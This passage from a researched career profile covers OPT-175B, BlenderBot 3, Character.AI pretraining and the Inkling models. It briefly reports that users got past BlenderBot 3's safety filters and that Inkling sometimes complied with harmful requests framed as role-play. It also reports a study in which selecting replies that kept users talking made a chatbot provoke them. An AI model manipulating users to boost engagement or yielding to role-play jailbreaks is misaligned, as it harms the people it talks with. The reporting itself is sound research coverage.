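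It does not explain why the loss sometimes fails to recover. The researchers also did not compare Adam with another algorithm at this scale, which they agreed was needed to confirm that Adam is the cause. Since OPT-175B was not one of the four models, its failures may have had other causes. All the remedies they discussed have drawbacks. For example, a lower learning rate makes training longer, and smaller batches leave processors idle. They concluded that there was "no silver bullet". Even so, the original version of Adam is still very popular and works well in practice, according to *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026).

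### Bias, toxicity and unsafe replies

Zhang and colleagues also tested OPT-175B for harmful output, mostly in comparison with GPT-3. On CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model rates the stereotyped sentence in a pair as more likely, OPT-175B scored 69.5 percent and GPT-3 scored 67.2 percent. On StereoSet, which combines measures of stereotyping and language ability, OPT-175B scored 60.0, close to GPT-3's 60.8; higher scores are better. When the researchers had OPT-175B continue 10,000 text openings, 25 times each, it produced toxic language more often than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM.

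OPT-175B recognized hate speech better than GPT-3, with an F1 score of .812 against .672 in the best setting. The researchers suspected that unmoderated social media posts in the training data had made the model better at detecting and producing toxic text. They also suspected that OpenAI's paid service included safety controls that the original GPT-3 lacked, which would make the toxicity comparison uneven too.

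For conversation, they compared OPT-175B with the first BlenderBot, which has 2.7 billion parameters, and with that same model before fine-tuning, when it had been trained only on Reddit. The table gives the percentage of replies flagged as unsafe in four kinds of conversation.

| Model | Safe | Realistic | Unsafe | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 30.0 | 26.1 | 45.0 | 43.9 |
| First BlenderBot | 2.8 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 19.4 |
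| OPT-175B | 3.3 | 26.1 | 56.7 | 28.3 |

The researchers called OPT-175B roughly equal to the Reddit-only model. This understates its advantage in safe conversations, where it was about one-ninth as likely to give an unsafe reply, but it did worst of the three models when the other speaker was offensive. BlenderBot did best on every measure with a small fraction of the parameters, which fits the 2020 finding that fine-tuning on polite conversations makes a chatbot safer.

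### Who could have the model

Meta released OPT on 3 May 2022 under a non-commercial licence. According to the paper, the models with up to 66 billion parameters would be available to everyone. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for OPT-175B. *GPT-Free*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, adds that military researchers and people working with biometric or surveillance data could not apply. It lists free models only up to 30 billion parameters, but the 66-billion-parameter model can now be downloaded from Hugging Face's public *opt-66b* page.

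The main reason given for the release was that a few rich companies should not be the only ones able to study these models. In *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, Meta AI hoped the release would bring "more voices to the frontier". In the paper, Zhang and colleagues argued that the whole research community should define terms such as harm and bias, and that it needs models to examine in order to do so. Sharing one model would also spare others the cost and emissions of training their own.

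The team's own results could be used to argue against releasing OPT-175B. They had found that the model readily produced toxic language and that prompts to provoke it were "trivial to find". They had added no safeguards, because they aimed to replicate GPT-3. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot fix or withdraw their copies, and some people may ignore the licence. The team replied that outside researchers had to study such models before people used them widely. The team called the technology "premature for commercial deployment" and said that the restrictions on OPT-175B would direct effort towards measuring its limitations first.

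That is a decent answer for OPT-175B, but a weaker one for the models that anyone could download. The bias and toxicity tables cover only the largest model, so users of the others had no equivalent figures. Meta AI's *OPT-175B large language model applications* listed researchers' proposals for using OPT-175B, as varied as protein design and the analysis of bias in survey interviews. Open models have since become far more capable. As of late 2026, the best ones, from Chinese developers, are only some months behind the strongest closed models.

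### BlenderBot 3 meets the public

In August 2022 Meta turned OPT-175B into a chatbot and put it on a public website. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu et al., 2022) describes the chatbot and lists eighteen authors, including Roller and Goyal. Kurt Shuster, Jing Xu, Mojtaba Komeili and Da Ju were equal first authors.

BlenderBot 3 produces a reply in several steps, using the same network for each. It first determines whether to search the web. If so, it writes a query, sends it to a search engine and copies out a relevant passage from the results. It also determines whether to consult its long-term memory, a list of short notes about the conversation. After a user mentions a black cat, for example, it might store "I have a black cat." Finally, it writes a reply based on the conversation and any passage or note it has retrieved.

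Crowdworkers who asked for help with open-ended tasks judged 64.8 percent of BlenderBot 3's replies good, compared with 24.8 percent for the first BlenderBot and 43.0 percent for OPT-175B prompted with a few examples. In ordinary short chats, BlenderBot 3 was more knowledgeable than the first BlenderBot and made fewer factual errors, but crowdworkers found a smaller share of its replies engaging (88.1 percent against 93.9).

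A safety classifier and a list of keywords checked both sides of the conversation. If either flagged a message, the bot changed the subject. It had prepared answers for topics such as self-harm and covid. Only adults in the United States could use the website, and they had to agree that Meta might publish their conversations without identifying details. They could mark any reply with a thumbs up or down and give a reason. The team wanted to use this feedback to train later versions, as Roller, Boureau and Weston had proposed in 2020.

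Users marked about 15 of the large model's 9,197 messages (0.16 percent) as rude or inappropriate. This is probably an undercount, because they gave feedback on only about 7 percent of messages. In laboratory tests without the filters, the model was safer than the first BlenderBot in most settings but worse against deliberate provocation. In that setting, 27.8 percent of its replies were flagged, compared with 16.1 percent of the first BlenderBot's. Shuster and colleagues acknowledged that users could still get past the filters, and gave examples.

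Within days of the launch, journalists reported that the bot had repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories and false claims about the 2020 US election. Joelle Pineau, a head of AI research at Meta, responded that such replies were painful to see but that public demonstrations were necessary for building robust systems. The technical report had already made this case, arguing that paid crowdworkers may not talk about what real users care about. But crowdworkers who reviewed a sample of user messages judged 31 percent of them bad, and 42 percent of those rude or inappropriate. In a companion study, other members of the team simulated training on feedback from users, half of whom were trolls. Judging users by their whole record, as well as message by message, cut the error rate from 31 percent to 12 percent. This made learning from the public look more feasible, but the researchers said that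 nobody should deploy a retrained model before studying its safety.

Roller also co-wrote Meta's November 2022 paper on Cicero, a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy and negotiates with people in ordinary language.

### What users' reactions teach a chatbot

Since few users press a feedback button, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tried to learn from how users continue the conversation. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, they used 3.1 million BlenderBot messages and the users' responses to them. They counted a message as good if, for instance, the user replied at all, wrote at least 20 words, or wrote at least five words that sounded joyful. For each criterion, they trained a classifier to predict from the conversation so far whether a message would meet it. A 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot then wrote 20 possible replies, and the classifier picked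 one.

Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the ordinary model's. In the table, "lead" is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost. The other columns give the percentage of replies with each property, as labeled by an OpenAI language model whose labels matched the researchers' more than 90 percent of the time.

| Signal | Lead | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
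|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | – | 17.0 | 9.0 | 32.5 |
| User replied | −1.0 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 47.5 |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0 | 12.5 | 46.0 |
| Joyful, at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 49.0 |

Selecting for replies that kept the user talking made the bot more controversial and less friendly, and people did not like it any better. Pang and colleagues suggested that the bot was provoking users into answering. Selecting for replies that drew long answers from users produced the most popular replies but also made the bot less friendly. Selecting for replies that users answered with joy was the safest option. It halved the share of controversial replies, and people still clearly preferred the bot.

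The 2020 position paper had warned against "engagement hacks", and here a simple measure of whether users stayed rewarded that sort of behaviour. The joy signal may also have a drawback. Pang and colleagues noted that a bot that avoids controversy might also avoid serious subjects such as social injustice, though they did not test this.

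## Work at Character.AI, Google DeepMind and Thinking Machines Lab

Roller left FAIR in 2023 and joined Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters written by its users. The service had launched in October 2022. The company's founding team included researchers who had built Meena, BlenderBot's main rival in 2020, while at Google, according to ZenML's *Scaling a High-Traffic LLM Chat Application to 30,000 Messages Per Second*, a summary of a talk by a Character.AI engineer.

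Roller describes the job at Character.AI as leading pretraining and training infrastructure. After that, Roller was a Senior Staff Research Scientist at Google DeepMind, and is now a member of the technical staff at Thinking Machines Lab. Roller gives no dates for these jobs. According to Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab*, Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, and others founded the lab in February 2025, so Roller cannot have started there earlier.

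No dated source appears to confirm Roller's present job at Thinking Machines Lab. Roller's undated Hugging Face profile lists the company, but this is weak confirmation because the profile also lists Character.AI, which Roller has left. The profile does not list Google, so Roller seems to be the only source for the DeepMind job.

### What leading pretraining involves

A pretraining run today uses trillions of tokens and thousands of graphics processors, and lasts weeks or months, according to TU Berlin's *Pre-Training at Scale*. Most of the important decisions come before it starts, including how to divide a fixed budget between a bigger model and more text. A well-known rule, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, is to increase both in proportion, with about 20 tokens for each parameter. By this rule OPT-175B, with 175 billion parameters, needed 3.5 trillion tokens, but its training text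 had only about 180 billion. The rule also goes against Roller's advice in 2020, then a common view, to train the largest possible model for a shorter time.

The model's design also affects what it costs to run. A chatbot's reply depends on the whole conversation, and recomputing all of it for every message would be very expensive. Character.AI kept the intermediate results in memory, which saved about 95 percent of the computation for each new message. Without this, its engineer said, "we would be bankrupt like tomorrow". The results take up a lot of memory because attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones, runs many times in parallel, and each copy normally stores its own results. Multi-query attention, in which the copies share one set, cut the memory needed to a fifth, but the company had to build it into the model during pretraining. ZenML reports that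 Character.AI did so after finding that the change did little harm to user engagement.

Another part of the job is numerical stability. Computers can process numbers faster if they store them with fewer digits, but the rounding errors can ruin a model. Ellis (2025) reports in *Character.AI's Kaiju* that the company's own models, called Kaiju, used 8-bit whole numbers. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, which have to cover the whole range of the data. If the range is −100 to 100, the values are about 0.8 apart, and 0.3 rounds to zero. With a range of −10 to 10, they are about 0.08 apart, and 0.3 rounds to about 0.31. Kim (2025), in *Character.ai Unveils Efficient Techniques for Large-Scale Pretraining*, describes a method called dynamic clamping, which recalculates the range so that small values do not round to zero.

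Kim also describes Attention Z-Reg, a method for keeping attention scores accurate in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. The numbers bfloat16 can hold are 1/128 apart between 1 and 2, but 2 apart between 256 and 512. Rounding of that size matters because a difference of 1 between two scores makes one token count 2.7 times as much as the other. Attention Z-Reg adds a term to the training loss to keep the scores in a range where the format is precise.

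The work also has to be spread over many machines. In a common arrangement, each group of processors has a copy of the model and handles a different part of the batch. The groups combine their gradients so that every copy makes the same update. The smallest Kaiju has 13 billion parameters, so one full set of its gradients takes up 26 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. Character.AI's Squinch algorithm compressed each number to 6 bits, which would reduce the set to about 10 gigabytes. Six bits allow only 64 different values, which could make the model less accurate. Kim writes that the models stayed accurate, but gives no measurements.

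Kim's summary describes two further methods that concern the training data. A "visibility mask" controls which tokens can affect each other, so that one batch can hold, for example, a conversation that branches into several possible replies. The other method reduces the storage needed for distillation, which trains a small model to match a large one's probabilities for the next token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, storing every probability would take 100,000 numbers for each position in the text, so Character.AI stored only a sample of them.

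Marin, a project that trains language models in public, had loss spikes while training a 32-billion-parameter model. The overall size of the model's gradient was usually about 0.2, but it often rose far above that just before a spike. The engineers had been scaling down any gradient above 1.0. After about 56,400 steps they lowered the limit to 0.2, much as the OPT-175B team had tightened its own limit. The spikes continued, so after about 72,200 steps they also limited the size of each update.

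At Character.AI, training also competed with the public service for processors. Large runs could last three months, and when one began, the company freed machines by letting users wait longer for replies. New models were also hard to evaluate. At one point, models expected to be much better than the old ones did no better, or worse, in tests on users. After three months, the engineers traced the problem to the chat software and fixed it with three lines of code. The software had left the users' messages out of the stored results, so the models had been continuing conversations that contained only their own replies.

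These accounts show what kind of work Roller oversaw, but not what Roller personally did. Kim credits Squinch to Noam Shazeer, a company co-founder, and names nobody else. ZenML does not mention Roller either.

### Google's agreement with Character.AI

In August 2024 Character.AI licensed its language model technology to Google. Its two founders, Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, returned to Google with some of the research team, and the company's general counsel, Dominic Perella, became interim chief executive. Reuters reported that the licence was non-exclusive, so Character.AI could still use the technology. Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025) puts the deal at $2.7 billion. Shazeer left Google DeepMind for OpenAI in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

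Google said it was hiring Shazeer and "a small number" of colleagues. The DeepLearning.AI news item *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* reports that 30 researchers, out of a staff of roughly 130, went to work on Google's Gemini model. ZenML gives the number as 32, "including the entire pre-training team".

Roller led pretraining at Character.AI and later worked at Google DeepMind, but it is not public whether Roller moved to Google under the agreement between the two companies. None of these accounts names Roller, and Roller's own account does not mention the agreement. Roller may have left Character.AI earlier or joined Google separately. It is also not public whether Roller worked on Gemini.

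Character.AI then began to rely more on other companies' models. In an announcement that Simon Willison quotes, the company said that its founders had needed to pretrain their own models but that "many more pre-trained models are now available". It planned to put more resources into post-training, the fine-tuning and other work done on a model after pretraining. It kept the option of using its own models, according to CRN's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal*. A year later it released software it had developed for fine-tuning DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open model, as it explained in *Character.AI Open Sources pipeling-sft* (2025). By December 2025, Kim reports, the company was focusing on open-source models. It had largely moved away from the kind of work Roller had led.

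### Tinker and the Inkling models

Thinking Machines Lab, by contrast, trains its own models from scratch. Its first product, though, was Tinker, a service for fine-tuning large models. According to Contrary Research, Tinker schedules the work across processors, keeps them synchronized and recovers from failures, so customers do not have to manage the hardware. Meta's engineers had done much of this work by hand for OPT-175B.

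The lab released its first open model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. It accepts text, images and sound, and writes text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) reports that the model has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them for each token. Like the networks in Roller's 2021 paper on hash layers, the model is a mixture of experts, but it sends each token to 6 of 256 experts instead of one, and also to 2 that process every token. Inkling was trained on 45 trillion tokens, about 250 times as many as OPT-175B.

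Anyone may download Inkling and use it commercially, whereas researchers had to apply for OPT-175B and could not use it for profit. But few people have the hardware to run Inkling. The full version needs about 2 terabytes of graphics memory (16 Nvidia H200 processors), and a compressed version needs about 600 gigabytes.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares Inkling with other models available that summer. The table's first score column covers difficult academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam, text only). The other two come from FORTRESS, which tests whether a model handles dangerous requests safely and whether it still answers harmless ones. Higher scores are better in all three columns.

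| Model | Weights | Academic questions | Dangerous requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | open | 29.7 | 78.0 | 95.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | open | 35.9 | 65.6 | 97.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | 35.9 | 36.0 | 98.5 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | closed | 47.2 | 82.4 | 98.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | 53.3 | 96.0 | 55.1 |

Inkling was less capable than the best models but relatively safe for an open model. Claude Fable 5 handled dangerous requests most safely but did far worse than the others on harmless ones.

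The lab also tested for flattery, manipulation and emotional dependence, partly by having outside testers hold long conversations with Inkling. It tested versions with the tendency to refuse suppressed to estimate how much the model could help someone planning a biological or computer attack. The lab concluded that Inkling added no material risk beyond that of existing open models. But Inkling sometimes complied with harmful requests presented as role-play, and the lab advised developers to add a separate safety classifier. BlenderBot 3 had such a classifier, but the lab cannot make users of an open model add one.

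Two smaller models followed. Inkling-Small, with 276 billion parameters, performs about as well as Inkling, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026). The newest, Inkling 2 Small, has 594 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token. The lab put it on Tinker on 5 November 2026 and planned to release the weights a week later, after outside safety testing (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). That order makes sense because the lab could fix any problems before people downloaded the model.

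The lab has disclosed less about how it made Inkling than Meta did about OPT-175B, whose logbook Meta published. Willison (2026) found Inkling's model card much shorter than usual for an American laboratory, and wrote that the document on training data had "almost nothing of interest in it".

The Inkling model card lists no staff, and the lab publishes its announcements under the company's name, so neither shows whether Roller worked on the models. Roller's job title, "member of the technical staff", is of little help because AI companies use it for many kinds of researchers and engineers. The lab recruits pretraining specialists, and its job advertisement *Research, Pre-Training Science* places them "at the core of our roadmap".

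### Why the papers stop

Roller was an author of at least 23 papers from the years at FAIR. The last known one is the July 2023 study of users' reactions to BlenderBot. Roller says that later work is unpublished because it concerns pretraining and is commercially sensitive. This suggests that Roller continued to work on pretraining after Character.AI, though Roller does not say so for each job.

The explanation is believable, because a company that has spent heavily on better ways to train models has good reason not to tell its competitors about them. In December 2025, more than a year after its pretraining team had gone to Google, Character.AI published the methods that Kim summarizes. By then the company had less to lose by describing them.

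This is still a big change from the openness of the OPT project. But the reason Roller has given for not publishing does not imply a belief that such research should be secret, and working at a lab that releases its models does not show what Roller thinks about openness now.

Apart from this explanation, Roller seems to have made no public statement about training, scaling, openness, chatbot safety or AI risk since leaving FAIR. The 2020 podcast interview remains the fullest source for Roller's views on scaling and chatbot safety, and it predates OPT, the public trial of BlenderBot 3 and all three later jobs.
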